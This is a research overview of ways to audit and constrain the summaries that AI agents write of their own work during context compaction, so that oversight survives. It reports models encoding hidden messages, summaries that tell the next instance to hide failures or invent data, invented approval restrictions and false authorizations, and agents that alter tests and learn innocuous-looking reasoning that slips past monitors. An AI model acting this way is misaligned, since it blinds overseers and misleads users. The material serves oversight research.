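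Anthropic has used a version of the test that involves further training. According to *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz et al., 2026), it was the only leading developer to have publicly reported tests meant to rule out encoded reasoning. Anthropic collected reasoning from a reward-trained model, had another model paraphrase it, and trained one copy of the base model on the originals and another on the paraphrases. If the first copy performed better, that would be evidence of a code, but the paraphrases may also be worse for ordinary reasons, such as missing steps. The test can also miss a code, because the base model may fail to learn one that the original model used well.

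### Changing the reader

In the reader-swap test, an unrelated model continues from the summary in place of the agent's own. Li and colleagues did the reverse when they kept the agent and changed the model that wrote its summaries. A simple comparison of success rates would be misleading, because the unrelated model may be better or worse at the task itself. Anwar and colleagues therefore measure how much the text helps each reader. If *U* is a reader's success rate, the steganographic gap is

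Δ = [*U*(own, with text) − *U*(own, without)] − [*U*(other, with text) − *U*(other, without)]

Suppose the agent's own model solves 30% of tasks without the summary and 80% with it, while the other model goes from 40% to 65%. The summary raises the first model's score by 50 percentage points and the second's by 25, so the gap is 25 points. Dividing that gap by the first model's 50-point gain gives 0.5, which means the other model gained only half as much from the summary.

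To test the measure, Anwar and colleagues trained models to track a coin through a series of flips while writing in code words. One model used "Sun" for heads and "Moon" for tails, and another could also use "East" and "West". The normalised gap was 0.92 when a model with no code words read the four-word model's text, and 0.29 when the two-word model read it. When the model with no code words read the two-word model's text, the gap was 0.70. The reader lacked two of the writer's code words in both the 0.29 and 0.70 cases, so counting unfamiliar words does not show how much a reader will miss.

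An outside model may also work out the code. The gap shrank as the researchers let the outside model think for longer, and that model increasingly stated what "Sun" and "Moon" meant. In another experiment, with text in a cipher, models based on GPT-4.1 were better than models based on GPT-5 at reading what a version of GPT-4.1 had written. Sharing a base model with the writer may have helped, though GPT-5's stricter safeguards could also explain the difference. A shared base model doesn't guarantee good reading, since even separate training runs of the same model can become less able to read each other's text.

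The test's main blind spot is a message that other models can read but a person would overlook. Anwar and colleagues trained a model to summarize loan applications and then decide on each loan from its summary alone. In the training data, English applicants were always rejected and Welsh applicants always accepted. The reward penalised any mention of nationality but favoured a negative tone for English applicants and a positive tone for Welsh ones. The trained model reached about 90% accuracy, compared with the 70% it would have reached using the legitimate rule, based on income and expenses. The base model could use the tone just as well without this training, so the test found no positive gap.

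A swap can also fail because the new reader is bad at taking over someone else's work. The control is to give it the full history as well. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) reports such a comparison for three models. Fresh agents with a complete record of earlier work did about as well as the agents that had done the work, but their scores fell by 0.72 to 0.92 marks when the record had to fit into 300 characters. If an unrelated model does well with the history and badly with the summary, it can evidently do the task, so the summary must be unreadable to it or incomplete.

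### Replacing single sentences

A summary can do harm in plain language, without any hidden code. OpenAI has reported summaries from reinforcement learning in which a model told its next instance to hide failures or to invent missing data without disclosing it. According to *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (Chu, 2026), OpenAI flagged such instructions in 2.15% of one model's summaries and 0.27% of another's, and said that better grading lowered the rate in later runs. In another case, the instance reading a summary obeyed restrictions that the instance writing it had made up.

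The replay test measures how a suspect sentence in the summary affects the reader. The auditor restores the files and tools to their state at compaction, replaces the sentence with neutral filler of similar length, and reruns the reader with the same random seeds. A control run replaces a different sentence instead, to check whether any edit would change the reader's behaviour.

In an audit published in November 2026, Chu used this method on summaries by three small open models. Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b worked on every set of tasks, and Qwen3-14B only on the development tasks, which Chu used to set up the method. The tasks simulated office work, such as merging customer records, publishing reports and changing code. Each task had a permission ledger listing which actions were allowed, which were forbidden and which needed approval from a named person. An event log recorded approvals given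 or withdrawn during the task. The ledger and log together provided an answer key that did not depend on the summary. The reader received the summary and the standing instructions but not the user's original request.

Chu looked for two kinds of false statement. An unsupported restriction makes an allowed action sound forbidden or subject to approval, and an unsupported authorization makes a forbidden or unapproved action sound permitted. A program flagged possible cases, and two instances of Claude Opus 5.5 judged them separately. Both judges confirmed the following in one set of new tasks.

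| Model | Summaries | Unsupported restrictions | Unsupported authorizations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1,044 | 13 (1.2%) | 1 (0.1%) |
| gpt-oss-20b | 1,094 | 26 (2.4%) | 14 (1.3%) |

The 95% confidence intervals for restrictions were 0.7% to 2.1% and 1.6% to 3.5%. If the judges were right, these rates are minimums, because nobody read the summaries that the program had not flagged. The judges agreed closely with each other, but they were copies of one model. Chu labelled 60 items by hand and had limited agreement with the judges (a kappa of 0.38, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Chu also found more false statements than they did.

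Chu then replayed the confirmed cases, running the reader four times with each version of the summary. The table shows the number of runs in which the reader asked for confirmation, for restrictions, and the number in which it acted without permission, for authorizations.

| Replay | Original summary | Neutral filler | Summaries with a lower / higher rate | *p* | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
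| Restrictions, development tasks | 251 of 256 | 151 of 256 | 39 / 1 | < 0.001 | Exploratory |
| Restrictions, new tasks | 126 of 148 | 119 of 148 | 8 / 5 | 0.58 | Specified in advance, not significant |
| Restrictions, follow-up | 121 of 156 | 106 of 156 | 16 / 5 | 0.027 | Planned after the previous result |
| Restrictions, fixed compaction point | 118 of 136 | 107 of 136 | 8 / 2 | 0.11 | Specified in advance, not significant |
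| Authorizations, two sets pooled | 24 of 120 | 7 of 120 | 10 / 0 | 0.002 | Post hoc |
| Authorizations, later set | 17 of 48 | 11 of 48 | 3 / 1 | 0.63 | Not significant |

The *p*-values come from a sign test, which ignores summaries whose rate did not change. If the filler had no effect, each remaining rate would be equally likely to rise or fall. With ten changes, all downward, *p* is 2 × (½)¹⁰, or about 0.002.

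The result for false approvals is striking but tentative. Replacing other sentences left unauthorized actions at 25 of 120, and there were none with the full history. In the clearest cases, the summary included an approval but left out its later withdrawal. But Chu decided to pool the two sets after seeing the results, and neither was significant alone (*p* = 0.063 for each). All ten summaries that changed came from gpt-oss-20b, on only four kinds of task.

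The evidence on restrictions is weaker. The follow-up effect came mostly from Qwen3-8B, and leaving out either of two groups of its tasks raised *p* to 0.096. Most restrictions in the new tasks arose when the agent asked to act on the wrong target, was refused, and concluded that the action itself needed approval. With that conclusion deleted, the reader still did not know which target was allowed. When Chu replaced it with the true permission, including the target, requests in the first set of new tasks fell from 126 to 43 of 148. A replay can therefore leave behaviour unchanged because the summary is also missing a fact, which editing its existing sentences would not restore.

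The method can detect a strong effect. When Chu planted a false approval in clean summaries, readers took the tempting action in 53 of 142 runs, compared with one after filler replaced the approval. In an early batch, Chu also combined replay with a reader swap, giving gpt-oss-20b summaries by Qwen3-8B that the program had flagged for restrictions. gpt-oss-20b asked for confirmation in all 72 runs before the edit and in 58 after it, while Qwen3-8B did so in 72 runs before and 53 after. The two models responded similarly to the false restrictions, as one would expect if the summaries stated them plainly.

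The archived histories also helped explain where the restrictions came from. In 46 of 64 cases from the development tasks, the agent's earlier reasoning had linked the action with approval, often as a guess. Chu replaced a vague sentence in the standing instructions, "Some actions need approval," with one limiting approval to actions for which the rules or the user required it. In tests specified in advance, the share of summaries with unsupported restrictions fell from 5.0% to 1.8% on the development tasks and from 1.8% to 0.3% on new ones. Agents asked for necessary approvals about as often as before.

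Chu did not use an outcome reward to train any of the three models to summarize, so the rates don't show what such training does. Larger models also made false statements. In exploratory checks, the judges confirmed unsupported restrictions in 1.3% of summaries by gpt-oss-120b, 1.7% by Qwen3-235B and 0.3% by Kimi K2.6.

Replay tests only the sentences that someone selects, so it can miss a message spread across the whole summary. Replacing a sentence with filler also removes anything else the sentence contained, such as the next step.

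### Comparing the summary with the agent's next steps

An auditor looking for omissions has to decide which of the many missing facts matter. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Slipstream*, let the agent's own behaviour decide. In their system, also called Slipstream, the agent keeps working from the full history while a second process writes the summary. The next few steps therefore show what the agent does when it has lost nothing. A judge model then makes two checks:

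1. Does the summary contain the facts, limits and results that the agent used in those steps?
2. Does it support the same plan?

If the summary scores less than 7 out of 10, the system repairs it before the agent relies on it. In one example, an agent had finished removing calls to a function from one file and was supposed to leave a second file alone. The summary included an instruction to remove the function everywhere. An agent with only that summary broke the code, whereas an agent with the original history correctly ran the tests next.

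Chen, Pan and colleagues found that omissions accounted for about 90% of compaction failures. In web searches, 97% of errors began to affect the agent's behaviour at the first step after compaction, and the rest at the second. In coding, 60% did so at the first step, 88% by the third and 96% by the sixth. Writing a summary took as long as 2.1 search steps or 3.7 coding steps on average, so the comparison over that period covered most errors but not all.

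The judge rejected 1.0% to 3.5% of summaries in the search tasks and 5.4% to 8.5% in the coding tasks. Success rates were 1.3 to 4.6 percentage points higher than with ordinary compaction in search, and 2.6 to 8.8 points higher in coding. Writing the summary in parallel without judging it barely improved success rates, so the gain came from the judging. A judge with only 2 or 3 billion parameters worked nearly as well as the 9-billion-parameter model that ran the agent. The models were small and compacted far more often than most agents do, after as few as 4,000 tokens in coding.

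Slipstream is limited as an oversight tool because it compares the summary with the agent's plan, not with the user's wishes. If the agent in the shop example intends to leave `test_export_totals` switched off, a summary with the instruction "keep the test configuration as it is" supports that plan and can pass. The judge would also have no basis for penalizing a summary that omits the rule about the payments database unless the agent used that rule within the next few steps.

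Other methods test facts the agent does not need right away. *Evaluating Context Compaction on the Questions That Come Later* (2026) scores summaries on questions the summarizer had seen and on others it had not. *SUMONE* (2026) hides parts of the original history and measures how well a model can reconstruct them from the summary and the remaining context. SUMONE does this to train a summarizer, but an auditor could hide the user's rules in the same way and test whether the summary lets a model recover them.

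### Decoding the model's internal activity

If a summary is in a code, its meaning may still be visible inside the model that writes or reads it. In *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability*, Fang and Marks (2025) tested this on a chain of thought. They trained a 70-billion-parameter model to reason in ROT-13, a cipher that moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, while answering in English. They then tried to recover the reasoning without the cipher's key or any translated examples.

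The main tool was the logit lens. A language model normally turns the activity of its last layer into probabilities for the next token. The logit lens applies that final step to an earlier layer to show which word the model appears to be representing there. As the model wrote each encoded word, its middle and later layers often represented the English original, most clearly around layer 58.

Fang and Marks collected the most likely word at each position, dropped repetitions, and had a small model turn the remaining words into readable paragraphs. A larger model compared these reconstructions with the true reasoning on 50 multi-step questions. The reconstructions from layer 58 scored much higher than those from layer 40, and keeping only words above a confidence threshold improved them further.

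The cipher was an easy case because every encoded word has exactly one English equivalent. The brief training may also have left most of the model's English representations in place. A code that develops over long reinforcement learning could be further from English, and the order of two file names may not correspond to any word. The method also requires access to the model's internal activity, so customers of a closed model cannot use it. A developer could decrypt its own encrypted summaries and apply the method to them.

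### Estimating how much information gets through

None of these tests gives the total amount of information in a summary. He, Narayan and colleagues (2026), in *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Agentic System Design*, estimate it for compressor models, which condense a document for another model to use. Their measure is mutual information, the amount that knowing one text reduces uncertainty about another. They take *N* documents and compare how likely a summary *z* is given its own document *x* with its average likelihood over all *N*:

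*I* ≈ average of log₂ [*p*(*z* | *x*) / mean of *p*(*z* | *x*′)]

where *x*′ runs over the *N* documents, including *x*. Suppose there are four agent histories, and a summary is 13 times as likely given its own history as given each of the others. The mean is then (13 + 1 + 1 + 1)/4 = 4 in the same units, and the summary carries log₂(13/4), or about 1.7 bits. A summary as vague as "some work is finished and some remains" might be equally likely for all four histories and would carry 0 bits.

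A study by He and colleagues found that a compressor with 7 billion parameters conveyed 5.4 times as many bits per token as a related one with 1.5 billion. Bits per token also correlated strongly with the performance of the model that received the summary (*R*² = 0.71), which makes it a useful measure of a summary's general quality.

The estimate is less useful for finding a particular fact, because it measures how much information a summary carries but not which information. It also cannot exceed log₂ *N* bits for *N* histories, which is only about 10 bits for 1,000 histories. A summary reaches that limit once it clearly belongs to one history, even if it omits every rule the user set.

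An auditor could measure what a summary reveals about one fact, such as whether a test is switched off, by using pairs of histories that differ only in that fact. If the writer chooses wording A 90% of the time when the test is off and 10% of the time when it is on, the wording carries 0.53 bits about the test. The auditor would need the writer's own probabilities for this. A separate model that had not learned the code would assign both wordings the same probability in either case, and the estimate would be zero. He et al. used a separate model to calculate their probabilities because very small compressors gave unreliable values.

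### Which audit detects which failure

An auditor can find omissions only by comparing the summary with the archived history or with an independent record of the same events, such as Chu's ledger and log. Rewording the summary or giving it to a different reader cannot reveal a fact it omits. The table shows what each audit can detect under good conditions.

| Audit | Needs the archived history | Shorthand | Hidden message | Omission |
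|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | No | Sometimes, if rewriting destroys it | Yes, if the wording carries it and it affects behaviour | No |
| Reader swap | Only for the control | Yes, if the other model cannot follow it | Yes, if only the agent's own model can decode it | No |
| Replay with neutral filler | Only to check whether a sentence is true | Shows its effect, not its meaning | Only if it is in the chosen sentences | No |
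| Comparison with the agent's next steps | Yes | Only if the judge cannot follow it | No | Yes, if the agent soon uses the missing fact |
| Later questions or masked history | Yes | Only if the model answering cannot follow it | No | Yes, for the facts tested |
| Decoding internal activity | No | Possibly, as shown for a simple cipher | Untested | No |
| Mutual-information estimate | Yes | No | In principle, with matched histories and the writer's probabilities | Shows that information is missing, not which facts |

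## Limiting what a summary may carry, and the cost

Audits look for problems in summaries an agent has already written. Developers can also try to prevent those problems by changing how training shapes the summary, what the writer may put in it, or what text reaches the reader. Most of these restrictions make shorthand and hidden messages harder to use. Few prevent omissions, because restricting a summary's wording doesn't restore facts the writer left out.

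### Restrictions during training

Developers can leave the summary's tokens out of the loss, so that the outcome reward never directly reinforces their wording. The wording can still change as a side effect of training the actions. Li and colleagues left these tokens out in the masked version of CompactionRL, which kept most of the gain on SWE-bench Verified but little of the gain on Terminal-Bench.

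Another option is to train the writer but freeze the reader. Yi, Lei and colleagues (2026) did this in *Learning Agent-Compatible Context Management for Long-Horizon Tasks* because many widely used agents are closed models, whose weights outsiders can't change. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model to edit an agent's context after every step and left the agent unchanged. A frozen reader can't learn a new code, but the writer can still use any shorthand the reader already understands.

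A writer trained for one frozen reader may also learn that reader's quirks. Developers could prevent this by drawing the reader at random from several models in each rollout. Suppose only one of four readers takes "reviewed" to mean "skipped", and the task fails whenever the reader misunderstands the word. A summary that says "reviewed" when it means "skipped" then succeeds in a quarter of rollouts, while one that says "skipped" succeeds in all. The readers should come from different developers, since related models may share conventions.

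Varying the readers would make training more expensive and the reward noisier, because some readers are better at the task than others. Different readers may also need different summaries. Yi and colleagues found that the models they trained for stronger agents kept more of the original text, while those for weaker agents compressed more. A trained model worked best with new agents that were about as capable as the original one.

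Developers can also use a KL penalty to keep the writer close to its starting model. Applying the penalty only to summary tokens would leave the agent free to change how it works. But the penalty discourages all new wording, including useful additions such as a report of a skipped test.

### Restrictions on the writer

A developer can assign the summarizing to a separate model it trusts, such as an older one that was never trained on the agent's reward. The agent then can't choose the summary's wording, but it can still phrase its notes so that parts of them are likely to end up in the summary.

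A separate summarizer can also save time. In *CoMem* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a small model compresses the history in the background while the agent takes its next *k* steps using the previous summary and the latest turns. On SWE-bench Verified, this made the agent 1.4 times as fast as one that kept its whole history, while preserving most of its performance.

The saving comes from memory. To write each token, a model has to read stored numbers for every earlier token in its context. The time saved per token is

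(*L*_full − *L*_sum) *S* / *W*

where *L*_full and *L*_sum are the context lengths without and with the summary, *S* is the memory needed per token of context, and *W* is how fast the chip reads memory. For one model with 32 billion parameters, a context of 64,000 tokens takes up 16 GB. Cutting it to 8,000 tokens avoids reading 14 GB. At 3,000 GB per second, that saves almost 5 milliseconds for every token the agent writes.

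Summarizing in the background also leaves time to check a summary, as Slipstream does. But Zhang and colleagues train the small model in CoMem with reinforcement learning, rewarding summaries that lead the agent to act as it would with the full history, so the model is not a trusted summarizer in the safety sense.

Fixed fields go further, because software can fill some of them without a model. At the compaction in the online shop example, the harness could produce this:

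> **User's limits (copied):** Do not edit the tests. Ask before touching the live payments database.
> **Tests (run at compaction):** 211 passed, 0 failed, 1 skipped (`test_export_totals`).
> **Files changed (from the log):** `refunds.py`, `tests/test_export.py`.
> **Next steps (written by the agent):** Convert the amounts in `export.py`, then run all tests.

The agent chooses its own words only in the last field. The other fields show a monitor that the agent skipped a test and edited a test file, whatever the agent would have preferred to report, but they don't show why.

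*RECAP* (Jiang, Brbic and Moor, 2026) uses a simpler safeguard. Its harness puts the original task prompt back into the context after every compaction, so it stays in context even if the summary omits it. The harness does not protect instructions the user gives later. *FoldAct* (Shao, Miao and colleagues, 2025) divides the summary into one field for the agent's reasoning and another for facts it has found, but the agent decides what to write in both.

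Text produced by a fixed rule can also work better than a trained summary. Cao and Xie gave a small model 64 multiplication problems in one prompt and cut its reasoning every 2,048 tokens. It solved 72.9% of the problems with summaries from an untrained model and 82.2% with summaries from a trained one. It solved 87.5% when a program wrote a note in a fixed format, listing the finished problems, the latest answers and the current problem. This task suits a fixed format unusually well. It would be much harder for a program to record why a coding agent had rejected a particular repair.

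Length limits do little against short hidden messages. Jeong and colleagues give an upper bound on what a summary of at most *K* tokens can carry:

*K* ln |*V*| + ln 2 nats

where |*V*| is the number of different tokens the model can write, and a nat is about 1.44 bits. For 1,000 tokens and a vocabulary of 150,000, the bound is about 17,200 bits. A tight limit can rule out a long hidden plan, but it also encourages shorthand and removes ordinary facts. When Cao and Xie cut their untrained summarizer's limit from 512 to 128 tokens, the share of facts it kept on Futoshiki puzzles fell from 33% to 16%. The share of its statements that were wrong or unsupported also fell, from 12.3% to 4.7%.

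Links to archived sources make a summary easier to check without restricting its wording. If a summary says "`test_export_totals` is off (step 5)", a monitor can open step 5 and read the agent's reason. Yi and colleagues' method already produces something similar. Each edit lists the messages it replaces and gives a short reason, which the harness removes before the agent continues. They ask for the reason because it improves the edits, but a developer could save it for auditors. Links can also help a monitor find omissions. For example, if the agent changed a test file in a step that the summary doesn't link to, that step would be worth opening.

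### Paraphrasing before the reader continues

A developer can also have another model paraphrase every summary and give the reader only the paraphrase. This is meant to destroy any hidden message, whereas an auditor paraphrases to detect one. Paraphrasing can also remove private meanings. For example, if the summary used "reviewed" in a private sense, the paraphrase might replace it with "checked", which has no private meaning. The reader might then fail at the task, but it would no longer have information that the monitor lacked.

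If the developer also paraphrases summaries during training, the writer earns reward only for content that survives the rewriting. This removes much of the incentive to develop a code based on wording. Paraphrasing doesn't remove the choice of which facts to mention, or an explicit instruction to leave a test switched off.

Rewriting a 1,000-token summary takes little compute compared with the 100,000 tokens of work it replaces. The greater risk is losing details, though Hristov's experiments with agents' earlier reasoning suggest that checking each rewrite for missing facts can largely prevent this.

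Most of these measures were in use for other reasons before anyone needed them for oversight.

| Measure | Who has used it | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving summary tokens out of the loss | Li and colleagues, for summaries | To find out what rewarding them adds |
| Frozen reader | Yi and colleagues, Jeong and colleagues, Cao and Xie, for summaries | To help a model without retraining it |
| KL penalty | Common in reinforcement learning, used by Jeong and colleagues for summaries | To keep a model close to its starting point |
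| Separate summarizer | Wu and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues, for summaries | Performance and speed |
| Fixed fields | Li and colleagues, Shao and colleagues, for summaries | To organize the content |
| Length limits | Jeong and colleagues, Cao and Xie, for summaries | To save space in the context |
| Citing earlier turns | *Self-Credit*, for summaries | To assign credit |
| Paraphrasing | Roger and Greenblatt, for chains of thought | To prevent hidden reasoning |

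Paraphrasing is the only use in the table that was meant to improve safety, and Roger and Greenblatt proposed it for the chain of thought. Training for several readers at once would extend the frozen-reader method.

### Rewarding unchanged behaviour

A developer can change what the reward measures instead of restricting the text. Several methods assume that a good summary should lead the agent to act as it would have with its full history.

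**RECAP** adds a penalty for changes in behaviour to the outcome reward. Let *h* be the full history, *h̃* the context after compaction, *m* the summary, and *s* what the agent has done since the compaction. Jiang and colleagues define the summary's behaviour distortion as

*D*(*m*) = average of Σ KL[*π*(· | *h̃*, *s*) ‖ *π*(· | *h*, *s*)]

The sum runs over the tokens that the agent writes until the next compaction or the end of the task. Training then maximizes

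*J* = *J*_task − *λ* × average *D*(*m*)

where *J*_task is the expected outcome reward and *λ* sets the weight of the penalty.

The tokens of the summary receive −*D* as an additional reward, so the model learns to write better summaries. Each later token *a* also receives an advantage of log[*π*(*a* | *h*, *s*) / *π*(*a* | *h̃*, *s*)], which is positive if the full history would have made that token more likely. This trains the model to act on the summary as if it still had the history.

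Jiang and colleagues trained a model with 4 billion parameters on 300 tasks from each of two fields. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Training | BrowseComp-Plus | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward only | 58.2 | 46.8 |
| With the distortion reward for summaries | 56.7 | 47.9 |
| With the advantage for later actions | 60.3 | 47.1 |
| With both (RECAP) | 62.8 | 51.1 |
| Outcome reward, 128,000-token context without compaction | 63.8 | 55.5 |

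The distortion reward did little by itself, and on the search tasks it made summaries over 50% longer. The coding result also depended on *λ*. Two of the four values that Jiang and colleagues tried gave success rates of 46.3% and 46.5%, slightly below the rate from training on the outcome alone.

RECAP does not ensure that summaries stay readable. If the writer and reader both use "reviewed" to mean "skipped", the agent behaves as it would with the full history, and *D* does not change. The reader is trained together with the writer, and Jiang and colleagues use no KL penalty to keep the model close to its starting point.

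It does more for completeness than an outcome reward. Suppose that an agent with its full history would ask before touching the payments database 90% of the time, but only 20% of the time after a summary that omits the rule. The divergence at that decision is

0.2 ln(0.2/0.9) + 0.8 ln(0.8/0.1) ≈ 1.36

so the omission lowers the reward even if no test checks the rule. But the decision has to come up before the next compaction. The published code also averages the divergence over all the tokens that follow, so among 10,000 tokens this one decision would change the average by only about 0.0001. And if the agent with its full history intends to leave `test_export_totals` switched off, RECAP rewards a summary that preserves this intention.

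**Delta-KL**, the reward that Cao and Xie use, applies the same idea to a separate summarizer and a frozen reader. It starts from Δᵢ, the change in the log-probability of token *i* in a recorded continuation when the summary replaces the full reasoning. The reward is

*R* = average of [Σ *w*ᵢ min(Δᵢ, 0) / Σ *w*ᵢ]

where the average runs over several recorded continuations. The weight *w*ᵢ is the log-probability that the token loses when the reader has only the last stretch of reasoning, or zero if it loses nothing. A constant penalty applies if the summary reaches its length limit.

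Suppose a continuation contains three tokens. With only the last stretch of reasoning, "the" loses nothing, a file name loses 2 and a number loses 1. If the summary reduces the losses on the file name and the number to 0.3 and 0.9, the reward is −(2 × 0.3 + 1 × 0.9)/3 = −0.5. Cao and Xie added the weights, here 2 and 1, because the reward otherwise strongly favoured copying the last stretch, which can leave out information needed later. Taking the minimum with zero prevents gains on some tokens from offsetting losses on others.

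With a budget of 32,000 tokens, the trained summarizer beat an untrained one by 0.5 to 1.7 percentage points on mathematics and 3.2 to 12.0 on puzzles. At 128,000 tokens, the advantage on mathematics disappeared with the larger of the two readers. Cao and Xie suggest that the reader may have used the extra tokens to work out again what the weaker summaries had left out.

Delta-KL supports readability only indirectly, because the frozen reader has to understand the text. It rewards completeness only over the recorded continuations, which are at most 1,024 tokens long, so facts that matter only after that point don't affect the reward. After training, the summaries still contained only 27% of the facts in the mathematical reasoning, compared with 22% before.

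**FoldAct** gives summaries their own reward and loss, because they make up a small share of the tokens and would otherwise have little influence on training. The reward has two terms:

- Retention adds 0.2 if the task succeeds and the agent used the summary.
- Hallucination subtracts 0.2 if the agent writes a summary before it has any information to summarize.

The retention and hallucination terms do not ensure that summaries are complete or readable, despite their names. The retention term is another outcome reward, since it does not check which facts the summary kept. The hallucination term penalizes summaries written too early, but not false statements in summaries written later.

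Shao and colleagues also add a full-context consistency loss, KL[*π*(· | compacted context) ‖ *π*(· | full history)], computed on the tokens the agent wrote. This loss resembles the part of RECAP that trains later actions. It teaches the model to behave consistently after compaction but does not reward a summary for what happens next, so it doesn't directly ensure that summaries are complete or readable either.

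The consistency loss mainly helped by keeping training stable. Without it, the model began to write long, repetitive responses, and training collapsed at update 173. Adding the loss also raised the share of exactly correct answers from 26.7% to 29.5% on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts, but brought no improvement on PopQA, a set about less well-known subjects. It made each update take almost ten times as long, because the software had to process the full history again.

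In one published pair of summaries, the one from the model trained with the consistency loss left out the agent's account of its search. Shao and colleagues regard such details as redundant, but a monitor might need them.

None of these three methods rewards a fact that only an overseer needs. The reward that Jeong and colleagues use could be adapted to do so. Part of it is

log[*q*(*Y* | *z*) / *q*(*Y*)]

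where *z* is the summary, *Y* is a target such as the answer to a later question, and *q* is a critic trained beforehand to predict the target. A developer could choose "Did the agent break one of the user's rules?" as a target. If the critic gave the true answer a probability of 5% without the summary and 95% with it, the reward would be ln 19, or about 2.94. The developer would need an independent record of the true answer for each training task. The bonus would also have to outweigh whatever reward the agent loses by admitting the violation.

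### Why a monitor's verdict is a risky reward

A monitor could instead read each summary during training and lower the reward whenever it finds a problem, but the agent can avoid this penalty either by behaving better or by revealing less.

OpenAI tested such a penalty on the chain of thought in 2025. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues trained agents on coding tasks where the agents could cheat by changing the tests, which their instructions forbade. One agent only had to pass the tests, while another also had to avoid triggering a monitor that read its reasoning.

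The penalty helped in some ways. The second agent solved more tasks honestly and cheated less often than the first, but it still cheated at a significant rate. The monitor had caught nearly all of the first agent's cheating, but it eventually caught almost none of the second's. The second agent had learned to write harmless-looking reasoning before it cheated. Baker and colleagues could see this only because they had a separate test for cheating. A developer without one would have seen fewer alarms and might have concluded that the agent had stopped cheating.

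Penalizing a model for using particular words can teach it to use substitutes. In *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision*, a small model was penalized for using terms that it needed in its reasoning. It replaced them, and when the researchers penalized the replacements too, it found others. In one task, when the researchers started the model's reasoning with an arbitrary substitute, its accuracy fell from 98% to about 55%, close to chance, so its reasoning relied on the new terms as it had on the old ones. In another task, the model also learned to disguise names that it had never been penalized for using.

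Neither experiment involved summaries, but the shop example shows how the same problem could arise with them. Under the lenient checker, the summary that admitted the skipped test led to an average reward of 0.5, and the false summary led to 1. If a monitor subtracted 0.3 whenever a summary mentioned a broken rule, the reward for the honest summary would fall to 0.2, while the reward for the false one would stay at 1. Under the strict checker, the same penalty would leave the honest summary ahead, 0.2 to 0, but a penalty above 0.5 would put it behind. A monitor with the full history could penalize the false claim instead of the admission, but the writer could still learn to exploit whatever that monitor missed.

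Later experiments, from 2026, suggest a way to predict when such training makes a chain of thought harder to monitor. The researchers separate the reward for the final output from the reward for the reasoning text and ask whether a model could score well on both while still describing how it reached its answer.

- **Conflicting rewards** make this impossible. An example is a reward for passing tests by any means, combined with a penalty for writing about cheating.
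- **Orthogonal rewards** leave it possible. A model that must write only in capital letters can still describe a plan to cheat.
- **Aligned rewards** encourage text that also improves the answer, such as correct steps in a calculation.

The researchers trained models to put a backdoor into code and to track a coin through a series of flips. Monitorability fell when the rewards conflicted and stayed high when they did not. Conflicting rewards were also harder to optimize, which may explain why some earlier experiments showed no drop in monitorability.

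For summaries, this suggests that required headings are fairly safe and that penalties for admitting mistakes are dangerous. A length penalty could be either. In the coin task, one length penalty conflicted with the outcome reward and led to ambiguous abbreviations. However, the prediction assumes that the text describes the relevant reasoning. A summary can fail to mention that a rule was broken even when the rewards don't conflict, because mentioning it earns no reward.

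Developers can still use a monitor's verdict outside training, for example to stop an agent or call in a person. Baker and colleagues also tried discarding attempts that the monitor flagged and sampling new ones. This leaves the weights unchanged but can take a lot of compute. Midway through training, the agent that had never faced the penalty often failed to produce an acceptable attempt in 32 tries. Even without an explicit penalty, if users see summaries and choose the answers they prefer, training on those choices could favour summaries that make the work look good.

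### The price of restraint

Baker and colleagues expect that developers may have to accept slightly weaker or more expensive models to keep them monitorable, a tradeoff known as the monitorability tax. Published comparisons allow a rough estimate of this tax for summaries. None was designed to measure safety, so they show how a restriction affected performance but not how much it improved oversight.

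| Restriction | Compared with | Change in success rate, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| No reward on summary tokens | Full CompactionRL | −1.5 and −1.9 on SWE-bench Verified, −7.8 and −4.5 on Terminal-Bench |
| Untrained summarizer, frozen reader | Delta-KL training | −0.5 to −1.7 on mathematics, −3.2 to −12.0 on puzzles |
| Summarizer trained only to be short | Delta-KL training | −11.2 on competition mathematics |
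| Fixed format written by a program | Delta-KL training | +5.3 on multiplication |
| Separate trained summarizer, frozen agent | The agents' own untrained summaries | +7.3 on BrowseComp-Plus |
| Paraphrasing earlier reasoning | The original reasoning | −13.0 with ordinary paraphrases, +0.6 with checked rewrites |

On these figures, leaving summaries unrewarded lowers scores by less than 2 points on SWE-bench Verified and mathematics, and by between 3 and 12 points on command-line tasks and puzzles. The estimate is rough because the models were small by current standards, and some of the smaller differences are within normal variation between runs.

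The positive numbers are relevant to the claim that readability must reduce performance. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* proves that any limit on drift limits the best possible reward. But Sullivan and Koller do not establish how large the loss is, and they expect some tasks to need very little drift for an acceptable result.

All four agents tested by Yi and colleagues did better with summaries from the small trained model than with their own, and the average success rate rose from 22.1% to 29.4%. Li and colleagues also raised an agent's success rate by changing only the model that wrote its summaries. If these agents depended on a private language, they should have done worse with summaries by an unrelated model.

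The comparison by Yi and colleagues gave the small model an advantage. They had trained it for the task, with extra rewards for helping the agent find key documents, while the agents received no training and had to summarize and choose their next action in the same response. Summaries also did not always help. GLM-4.5-Air solved 32.6% of the tasks with its full history, 26.4% with the small model's summaries and 11.6% with its own.

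These results show that an agent can benefit from a summary without sharing the writer's weights. They are weaker evidence that people can read the summaries, because Yi and colleagues did not test this, and models can often read one another's shorthand. A writer and reader trained together might do even better with a private code. If Sullivan and Koller are right that drift comes mainly from learning unfamiliar tasks, preventing it would reduce performance most on problems that current models can't yet solve, and these comparisons include few of those.
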